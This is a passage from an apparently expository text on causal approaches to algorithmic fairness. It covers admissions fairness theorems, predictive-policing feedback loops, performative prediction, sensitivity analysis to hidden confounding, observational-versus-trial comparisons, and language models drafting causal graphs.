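Their example is an invented college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect academic preparation, and both affect the score on an admissions test. The college sees only race and test score. Whether an applicant eventually graduates depends on preparation and on admission. People who judge the college's policy value an admission at

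(chance of graduating if admitted) + λ (if the applicant is from the disadvantaged group),

where λ is zero or more and differs from person to person. Someone with λ = 0 cares only about graduation, and someone with a large λ cares mostly about diversity.

The researchers computed the best policy under each of several definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Everyone would prefer that other policy whatever their λ, so the fair policy is Pareto dominated.

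One of the definitions, counterfactual equalized odds, shows why this happens. It requires the college to admit both groups at the same rate among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. An efficient policy admits the most promising applicants in each group down to some cutoff, so with two groups there are two cutoffs to set. The number of places and the requirement of equal rates among those who would graduate together determine both cutoffs, so the rates among those who would not graduate will be equal only by coincidence.

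Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, the coincidence does not occur. "Almost every" has the sense in which almost every number between 0 and 1 differs from 1/2. The theorem also covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and conditional principal fairness, which compares admission rates among applicants with the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected. It rests on two main assumptions:

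- People agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about comparisons between groups.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that no large set of applicants has exactly the same value.

The theorem does not say how much better the alternative policy is, and in some cases the difference may be tiny.

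It is large for counterfactual fairness, which in the admissions example requires the college to admit every applicant with probability 1/2, regardless of test score. Some applicants have the highest probability of admission, p. Fairness requires p to equal the average probability for the applicants they might have been in the other group. Since none of those probabilities can exceed p, they must all equal p. If the applicants could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have probability p. Applying the same argument to that group shows that everyone in the first group must have probability p too.

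Path-specific fairness leads to the same lottery, even if the college wants to remove only the effect of race that runs from opportunities directly to test scores. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by score. Yet admitting the better-scoring half of each racial group would give the same racial mix as the lottery and produce more graduates.

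If changing an applicant's race would change the score by the same number of points for everyone, the college can avoid the lottery by using cutoffs that differ by that number. The earlier lending example worked because group membership added exactly one unit to everyone's debt. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects to vary more between people.

The theorem does not cover counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated is the same in both groups. Parity and the number of places are two conditions that the college can meet by choosing the two cutoffs, so an efficient policy may satisfy parity. But the researchers prove that no efficient policy can do so if the disadvantaged group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups follow a certain kind of beta distribution with a common bell-like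 shape. With equal cutoffs, the rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group would be less likely to graduate than the other rejected applicants. To equalise the shares, the college would have to set a higher cutoff for the disadvantaged group, which reduces diversity and the number of graduates.

### Fairness as a right

These results count against a definition of fairness if its purpose is to improve outcomes. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) contrasts this view with one that treats a fairness constraint as a rule that ethical decisions must follow whatever the consequences, and considers both defensible. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) associates causal and counterfactual fairness with the second view, because they concern how a decision is made as well as its outcome.

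On that view, an applicant may have a right that race not affect the decision, even if respecting the right means fewer graduates from every group. The theorem then describes a consequence of respecting the right but does not refute it. This reply is less convincing when applied to the lottery. Few people who object to the influence of race on test scores want colleges to ignore the scores, so the definition probably does not express the right they have in mind.

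Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to include the value of diversity in the objective, as λ does, and then choose the policy with the best expected results. This still requires causal reasoning to estimate how admission affects graduation, and it also requires finding out what people value. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) allows for positions in between. Earlier work had shown that group-specific cutoffs are optimal under several requirements of equal treatment, and the paper extends such results to partial fairness and to other principles, such as doing the best for the worst-off group.

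### Accuracy measured on biased labels

Models often appear less accurate after a bias is removed, which may be because they are tested on biased labels. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, but the records wrongly list 20 of group B's 60 as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records appears to be 100% accurate but is right about only 90% of the 200 applicants. A model that predicts repayment perfectly matches only 90% of the records, so switching to it appears to reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points but actually increases it by 10.

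In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) extend this argument to labels that may be accurate but reflect an unjust effect of a protected attribute. They evaluate models in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world where the attribute has no effect on the outcome. They build on Wick and colleagues (2019), who simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy then increased together.

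The researchers simulated loan applicants in an unfair world, where the protected attribute had effects, and a fair one, where it had none. They trained models on data from the unfair world, with increasingly strong penalties for giving the two groups different average predictions. Stronger penalties made the models perform worse on test data from the unfair world and better on data from the fair one.

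Nobody has data from the fair world in practice, so they approximated it with fairadapt and with warping, a related method that also preserves people's ranks within their group. They then trained and tested models on each version of the data, including 83,808 real mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of black ones. The table gives the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points, and the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

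| Data | Gap, simulation | AUC, simulation | Gap, mortgages | AUC, mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 17.5 | 0.887 | 19.1 | 0.716 |
| True fair world | 1.3 | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| Fairadapt | 1.8 | 0.886 | 1.1 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 1.8 | 0.893 | 0.6 | 0.713 |

The correction nearly closes the gap and leaves the AUC about the same. The evidence is stronger for the simulation, where the researchers could compare the corrected data with the true fair world. For the mortgages, they tested the models on labels that fairadapt or warping had produced. Both methods aim to remove differences between the groups, so a model without such differences will do well on these labels. The test cannot show that the labels are correct, because their correctness depends on the causal graph. The researchers also treat every effect of race on the outcome as unjust.

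If past discrimination has left members of one group with less savings and they default more often as a result, a model that accurately predicts defaults in a fair world will underestimate the lender's actual losses. Those losses are real, unlike the apparent loss of accuracy caused by wrong records.

### Patrols that create their own data

Decisions can also bias the data that later models learn from. Some police departments use predictive systems to choose where to patrol, and officers then record crimes in the places they patrol. If area A gets 90 of every 100 visits and area B gets 10, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to either area, the department will record nine crimes in A for every one in B, which will seem to justify the patrols.

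*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn that contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one recorded in B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the area its colour stands for, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

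If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If officers find crimes on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share approaches 100%.

With such a small difference, this takes a long time. If each started with ten records, B would on average have twice as many as A only after the department had recorded about 30,000 crimes. For much of that time, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime rates.

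The loop works faster when crime rates differ more or when the system deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first area. In the simulation, where each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round, that area's share approached 100%. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because the reports do not depend on patrols. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula for an urn that keeps all its records gives the first area a share of about 60%, which is closer to 56.7% but still too high.

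The department can correct the loop because it knows its own patrol rule. It can apply inverse-probability weighting to crimes discovered on patrol, dividing each area's count by the probability that it would send an officer there. Reported crimes don't need these weights. In 1,000 visits with a 90% share for A, officers would record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After weighting, these count as 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100, which matches the equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues use a version that randomly discards records, keeping 10% of those from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

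The same filter worked on PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes like earthquakes that can set off aftershocks nearby. With the filter, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct share, whereas without it they varied widely between simulation runs and did not settle at that share. The filter only changes the data that go into PredPol, so a department could use it without access to the system's code.

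The correction requires positivity, meaning that every area must have some chance of being patrolled. The simulations met this condition by choosing the area at random, with probability proportional to predicted crime, but a department that always patrols the highest-ranked areas would violate it. The correction also requires that recorded crimes reflect true crime once an officer is present. If officers overlook offences in one neighbourhood that they would record in another, weighting by patrol rates will not correct the difference.

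Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols with crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. PredPol on average detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings and had the smallest gap in patrols between black and white neighbourhoods in five. But patrols became more unequally distributed between individual neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six settings for one hot-spot method and three for the other.

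PredPol moved patrols towards black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. The gap did not grow steadily as in the urn model, because the pattern of real crime changed during the year. The simulation assumed that the recorded crimes were all the crimes that occurred and that residents everywhere report 40% of crimes, and it ignored any deterrent effect of patrols. It therefore shows how the systems respond to Baltimore's records, but it cannot show how biased those records already were.

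### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome being predicted. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments may cause the default. Researchers call this outcome performativity. The bank can't detect it by comparing borrowers with low and high predicted risk, because the borrowers' finances confound the comparison.

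Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before anyone trains or deploys a model. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance must then be an effect of the prediction. They estimate the number of people needed in each of the two groups as

n = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²),

where s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If a bad prediction raises the default rate from 20% to 30%, n is 144. If it raises the rate only to 21%, n is about 12,500. Even then the test would miss the effect about half the time, because at this sample size the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many people.

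The test also assumes that the prediction affects everyone in the same way, so it would miss an effect that helps some people and harms others by the same amount. Random predictions may be unethical when they determine, for example, whether a patient receives curative or palliative care.

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model's results on people who have reacted to its predictions carry over to a wider population. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample but fails on the population. They prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, although retraining on the altered sample can improve the guarantees on how well results carry over.

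The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one remedy, a hold-out set, which is a part of the population that the model's predictions are not allowed to influence. Developers can retrain the model on these people's outcomes, which its earlier predictions have not affected. The method resembles a lender's approval of a few random applicants, but it can harm the people in the hold-out set. If a hospital's model correctly identifies patients who need early treatment, those in the hold-out set may miss that treatment because doctors cannot act on the model's predictions for them.

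## When the causal model is incomplete or wrong

Most of the corrections described so far start from a causal graph, and they would produce a plausible number even if the graph were wrong. An analyst can test parts of the graph against data, look for bias it does not account for, and calculate how much an answer would change if an assumption failed. Comparisons with randomised experiments show how well adjustment has worked in practice.

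### What data can say about a graph

The missing arrows in a causal graph have testable implications. The chain training → skills → earnings has no arrow directly from training to earnings, so it implies that training and earnings are unrelated among people with equal skills. If trained people still earn more than equally skilled untrained people, the graph is wrong. Training may raise earnings in some other way, or an unrecorded trait may affect both training and earnings, but this test does not distinguish between these explanations.

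A graph can pass these tests and still be wrong, because different graphs can imply the same independences. The chain training → skills → earnings, its reverse, and the fork training ← skills → earnings all imply that training and earnings are independent given skills. If no variables share unmeasured causes, two graphs imply the same independences whenever they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked causes. Choosing between such graphs takes an experiment or outside knowledge, such as which event came first. Tests can also miss weak associations, and two paths with opposite effects can cancel and make linked variables look independent.

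The kidney-stone graph has no testable implications of this kind. Stone size affects treatment and cure, and treatment affects cure, so every pair is linked and any data on the three variables will fit the graph. The data would still fit if the availability of experienced surgeons also affected both treatment and cure.

Causal discovery algorithms run many independence tests and return the set of graphs consistent with the results. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tried one on 50,000 simulated observations of four variables. It correctly found that two of the variables had no direct link. But even knowing which variable came last, the researchers could not rule out hidden common causes that the true graph did not contain.

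### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, or a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. If an adjusted analysis still finds an association, something other than a causal effect is producing it.

In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues compared death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated Americans aged 65 and over. Vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death during the flu season, but a 61% lower risk before it, when a flu vaccine could hardly have prevented any deaths. Healthier people were apparently more likely to get vaccinated, so the difference during the season was poor evidence that the vaccine worked.

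Researchers can also use a negative control to choose covariates. In a study of a COVID-19 vaccine, Noa Dagan and colleagues assumed that the vaccine gave no protection in the first days after the first dose. They added covariates until vaccinated and unvaccinated people had similar infection rates during those first days.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, caution that passing such tests does not rule out confounding by unobserved variables. A negative control detects only confounders that also affect the control. For example, deaths before the flu season would reveal differences in general health between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but not a tendency of vaccinated people to avoid crowds during the season. Proximal causal inference uses negative controls as proxies to calculate a correction, but it requires further assumptions.

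### Combining a study with a trial

If a randomised trial covers the same treatment as an observational study, the difference between their results estimates the observational study's bias. The method in *Prediction-powered Generalization of Causal Inferences* (Demirel, Alaa and colleagues, 2024) is almost exactly the simple proposal to subtract the bias. It trains a model on observational data, uses the trial to learn how the model's error depends on patients' characteristics, and subtracts that error from the model's predictions for a new population.

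Suppose hospital records predict recovery for 70% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, but the true rates are 60% and 40%. In a population where 80% are older, the records predict a recovery rate of 54%, and subtracting the 10-point bias gives the correct 44%. A small trial with few older patients could not estimate their recovery rate well by itself. But if the bias is the same at every age, all the trial's patients help to estimate it. The method assumes that trial participants would respond like other people with the same recorded characteristics, and that everyone in the new population could have entered the trial. It makes no assumptions about the observational data.

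In *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) try to find the cause of a bias, which subtracting the bias does not reveal. They observe that a hidden variable matters more for some patients than for others. Where it matters more, they expect it to both increase the bias and make patients' treatment or outcomes harder to predict.

For example, suppose that a hidden variable is present in half of one group of patients. It raises their chance of treatment from 20% to 80% and their chance of recovery with treatment from 30% to 70%. Among those treated, 62% recover, but only 50% would if everyone in the group were treated, so the bias is 12 percentage points. Yet predicting who gets treated from the recorded data is no more accurate than tossing a coin. In another group, doctors treat 80% of patients regardless of the hidden variable. Treatment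 is easier to predict there, but there is no confounding bias.

The method therefore checks whether the bias is larger for patients whose entry into the study, treatment or outcome is harder to predict. The table gives the expected associations:

| Cause of the bias | Entry into the study | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and study populations differ in a hidden variable | zero | zero | positive |
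| Hidden confounder of treatment and outcome | zero | positive | positive |
| Hidden cause of selection and outcome | positive | zero | positive |
| Selection on both treatment and outcome | usually not zero | usually not zero | usually not zero |

The researchers tested this on the Women's Health Initiative. Its observational study suggested that combined hormone therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but its randomised trial found an increased risk. Many women in the observational study's treatment group had started the therapy before enrolling, and those who had an early heart attack or stroke were missing from that group. The associations were positive for entry, negative for treatment and positive for outcome, which fits selection on treatment and outcome.

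When the researchers restricted the treatment group to women who started the therapy soon after enrolling, the associations for entry and treatment shrank, but the association for outcome did not. They suspect that the trial and study populations also differed. When they deliberately hid the women's age and menopausal status, the associations for treatment and outcome rose, as expected with a hidden confounder.

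These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew the main problem with the study. The method also assumes that treatment is usually predictable where the hidden variable does not matter. If doctors in the second group had treated half their patients at random, treatment would have been as hard to predict as in the first group, even without any bias. The theory does not cover measurement error, and several mechanisms acting at once can blur the pattern.

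### Bounds instead of a single answer

When the graph and data do not identify an effect, they may still limit it to a range. Suppose 50 of 100 patients took a drug and 30 of them recovered, as did 20 of the other 50. If everyone had taken the drug, between 30 and 80 would have recovered, and if nobody had, between 20 and 70. The drug's effect is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points.

For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, a range calculated this way always spans 100 percentage points and includes zero. A larger sample does not narrow it, but further assumptions can. Calculating such a range is called partial identification.

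Rho and colleagues apply partial identification to counterfactual measures of fairness. Their method generates thousands of complete causal models that fit the graph and the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They tested it on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, using the data from Broward County, Florida, that Plečko and Bareinboim had also analysed.

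Rho and colleagues used a causal discovery algorithm and some background knowledge to get a graph in which race has no direct or indirect effect on the score. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and the researchers estimated the spurious effect at 23.5 to 27.7 points. By the usual definition of counterfactual fairness, the score is fair with respect to race. The researchers still think a spurious effect can be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's score, for example if the score depends on where people live.

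The conclusion that race has no direct effect came from the graph, not from the narrow range. If the direct and indirect effects are zero, the spurious effect must equal the observed gap, so the range mainly reflects uncertainty in estimating that gap. Plečko and Bareinboim used a different graph for the county's data and did find a direct effect of race on the score. The new method can combine results from several graphs, but in this study the researchers had narrowed the candidates to one.

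For age, where the graph allowed more paths, the ranges were much wider. The spurious effect of being over 30 could be anywhere from −26 to +32 points. The sign of the direct effect was also unclear. Its range was −23.5 to +0.1 points for members of one age group, but −0.4 to +9.8 points when averaged over everyone.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. In a linear regression, leaving out a confounder Z causes a bias of

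bias = γδ,

where γ is the difference in the outcome associated with one unit of Z when the treatment and recorded covariates are the same, and δ is the difference in Z associated with one unit of treatment when the covariates are the same.

After adjustment for stone size, the cure rate for kidney stones was 5.4 percentage points higher with open surgery than with the keyhole operation. Suppose an experienced surgeon raises the cure rate by 15 points with either operation. If, among patients with similar stones, the share of operations performed by experienced surgeons was 36 points higher for open surgery than for keyhole surgery, the bias would be 15 × 0.36 = 5.4 points, and open surgery would have no advantage. If the difference in shares were 18 points, half of the advantage would remain.

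It is hard to judge γ and δ for a vague confounder such as "political attitudes", because it has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett replace them with two shares of variance:

|bias| = SE × √df × √(R²_Y R²_D / (1 − R²_D)).

SE is the standard error of the estimated effect, and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the sample size minus the number of coefficients. R²_D is the share of the variance in treatment that Z explains beyond the covariates. R²_Y is the share of the variance in the outcome that Z explains beyond the covariates and treatment.

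Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, work through a survey of 1,276 refugees from attacks on villages in Darfur, Sudan. People who had been physically injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, after adjustment for village, sex and other characteristics. The standard error was 0.023, with 783 degrees of freedom. A confounder as strong as sex would have R²_Y = 12.5% and R²_D = 0.9%, so the bias would be

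0.023 × √783 × √(0.125 × 0.009 / 0.991) ≈ 0.022,

which leaves an effect of 0.075.

A study can report one number, the robustness value, as a summary. It is the share of the remaining variance in both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |estimate| / (SE × √df).

In the Darfur study, an unmeasured confounder would have to explain 13.9% of the residual variance in both the treatment and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. A confounder that explained 7.6% of both would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) reports that the equivalent figure was only 1.7% in a regression of intensive-care patients' 30-day survival on heart catheterisation.

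Whether 13.9% is reassuring depends on which confounders are plausible. A confounder three times as strong as sex would leave a positive but insignificant estimate of 0.030. One only a fifth as strong as village would turn the estimate into −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues consider the second case unlikely because the violence was largely indiscriminate within villages, but the calculation does not show this.

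Comparisons with recorded variables can also mislead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that several older methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the recorded variables are correlated with the missing one, as parental education may be in a study of schooling and wages. The review *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that most research on sensitivity analysis covers only unmeasured confounding, although other biases can also be serious.

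Hidden confounding can also make a fairness correction fail. In the lending example, debt was W = X + U_W, where X is group membership, and the fair score was 3(W − X). Suppose an unrecorded feature of neighbourhoods, which is not an effect of group membership, adds another 0.5 to the difference in average debt between the groups. An analyst who attributes the whole difference of 1.5 to group membership would use 3(W − 1.5X). An applicant with X = 1 and W = 2 would then score 1.5, but if she had belonged to the other group, her debt would have been 1 and her score 3. Her group membership still changes her score by 1.5 points. It would change the uncorrected score, 3W, by 3 points, so the correction halves the effect and reverses its direction.

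*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus et al., 2019) shows how to calculate the worst violation of counterfactual fairness that a given amount of confounding can cause. It gives a fast procedure for confounding between two variables and uses a numerical search to find the worst case when more variables are involved. A lender could use these methods to report how much hidden confounding its fairness guarantee can tolerate, instead of assuming there is none.

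### Whether adjustment recovers experimental results

The strongest test of a corrected estimate is to compare it with the result of a randomised experiment on the same question. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used a US programme that had given work experience to disadvantaged people chosen at random. In the experiment, the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by $886 on average. LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with men from national surveys and applied the usual statistical corrections. The results varied widely, and many were far from the experimental estimate or had the wrong sign.

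In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed a subset of the men with data on two years of earlier earnings. The experimental estimate for this subset was a gain of $1,794. Directly comparing participants with men in one of the surveys gave an estimated loss of about $15,000, because most of the surveyed men had much better prospects. Propensity score methods, which compared participants with similar men, gave estimated gains of roughly $1,500 to $1,800.

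Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd showed in 2005 that this success depended heavily on the choice of subset and covariates. In 2024, Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu found that modern methods give largely similar estimates when the groups overlap enough. But the same methods estimated an "effect" on earnings from before the programme, which is a failed negative control. Poor overlap explains some of LaLonde's failures, and unmeasured differences between the groups probably explain others. The surveys also measured earnings differently and covered different local labour markets.

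Medical studies have done better under favourable conditions. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, whose results Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues published in 2023, used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The researchers copied each trial's entry rules, treatments and outcomes as closely as the claims allowed, and adjusted for recorded differences between the patients:

| Trials | Correlation between trial and claims results | Same conclusion about statistical significance |
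|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| 16 with close imitation | 0.93 | 94% |
| 16 without | 0.53 | 56% |

A trial could not be imitated closely if, for example, it started treatment in hospital, where claims record individual drugs poorly, or made patients stop their previous medication. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from a difference in the question rather than from hidden confounding. But the researchers divided the trials this way only after seeing the main results, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears in the table. Many of the trials also compared two drugs for the same condition, which limits confounding because both groups need treatment.

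Online advertising provides a harsher test. In 2023, Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer published a comparison based on 663 randomised experiments at Facebook. They ignored the randomised control groups and compared users who had seen an advertisement with users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features. The table gives the median percentage increase in each kind of outcome:

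| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both treatment and outcome, did better than matching but still overestimated the median effect on final steps nearly fivefold. Both analyses covered the same campaigns and outcomes, so the error cannot be explained by a difference in the question. The advertising system selects users who are likely to respond, and the recorded features evidently did not capture everything that influenced its selection. The number of covariates is therefore a poor indicator of whether adjustment has removed confounding.

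### Graphs proposed by language models

Drawing a causal graph takes expertise, so several researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, Zanna and Sano (2025) combined GPT-4's answers about cause and effect with statistical associations. On a network of 20 variables about heart disease in newborns, their method found 12 of the 25 true arrows and proposed 8 incorrect ones. The best purely statistical method they tested did worse. On a network of 221 variables about nerve pain, most of the arrows their method proposed were correct, but it found only 7.5% of the 770 true ones.

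Even these scores are optimistic, because the researchers tuned their method's settings by comparing its graphs with the correct one, which someone who needs a graph would not have. The tuning used 1,000 trials for the smaller network.

An auditor could find a large bias or almost none in the same data, depending on which discovery method produced the causal graph. Zanna and Sano also estimated the total effect of age, sex and race on salary in a standard dataset, using graphs from five such methods. The estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.389. The graph from their own method gave 0.0077, but it left out race.

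Newer language models do better on an easier task. GPT-6 Astra reproduced most of the reference graphs in the test by Okanović and colleagues, but the models only had to decide which variables the protected attribute could affect and put those in causal order. The researchers then added every arrow that this order allowed. Even so, the weakest model, Llama 3-8B, matched the reference graph in only 12% of attempts. The researchers had also written ten of the twelve reference graphs themselves with help from a language model, which may have made them easier for other language models to reproduce.

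All nine of Astra's mismatches came from ambiguous variables. Five concerned the order of working hours and type of employer in the employment survey. The other four concerned a system that removes online messages, with the author's language as the protected attribute. The reference graph treats a message's content as an effect of language, but in three of five attempts Astra treated it as a background variable. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether "content" means the words someone writes or the idea they set out to express. Differences in removal rates that arise through content are an indirect effect of language in the reference graph but spurious in Astra's, so a user who asked the system to remove only indirect effects would get different results from the two graphs.

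Data would not settle this disagreement. If the background variables form a single block, a graph with every possible arrow between the variables implies no independence to test, like the kidney-stone graph. The user has to either define "content" or run the correction under both graphs and report both answers.
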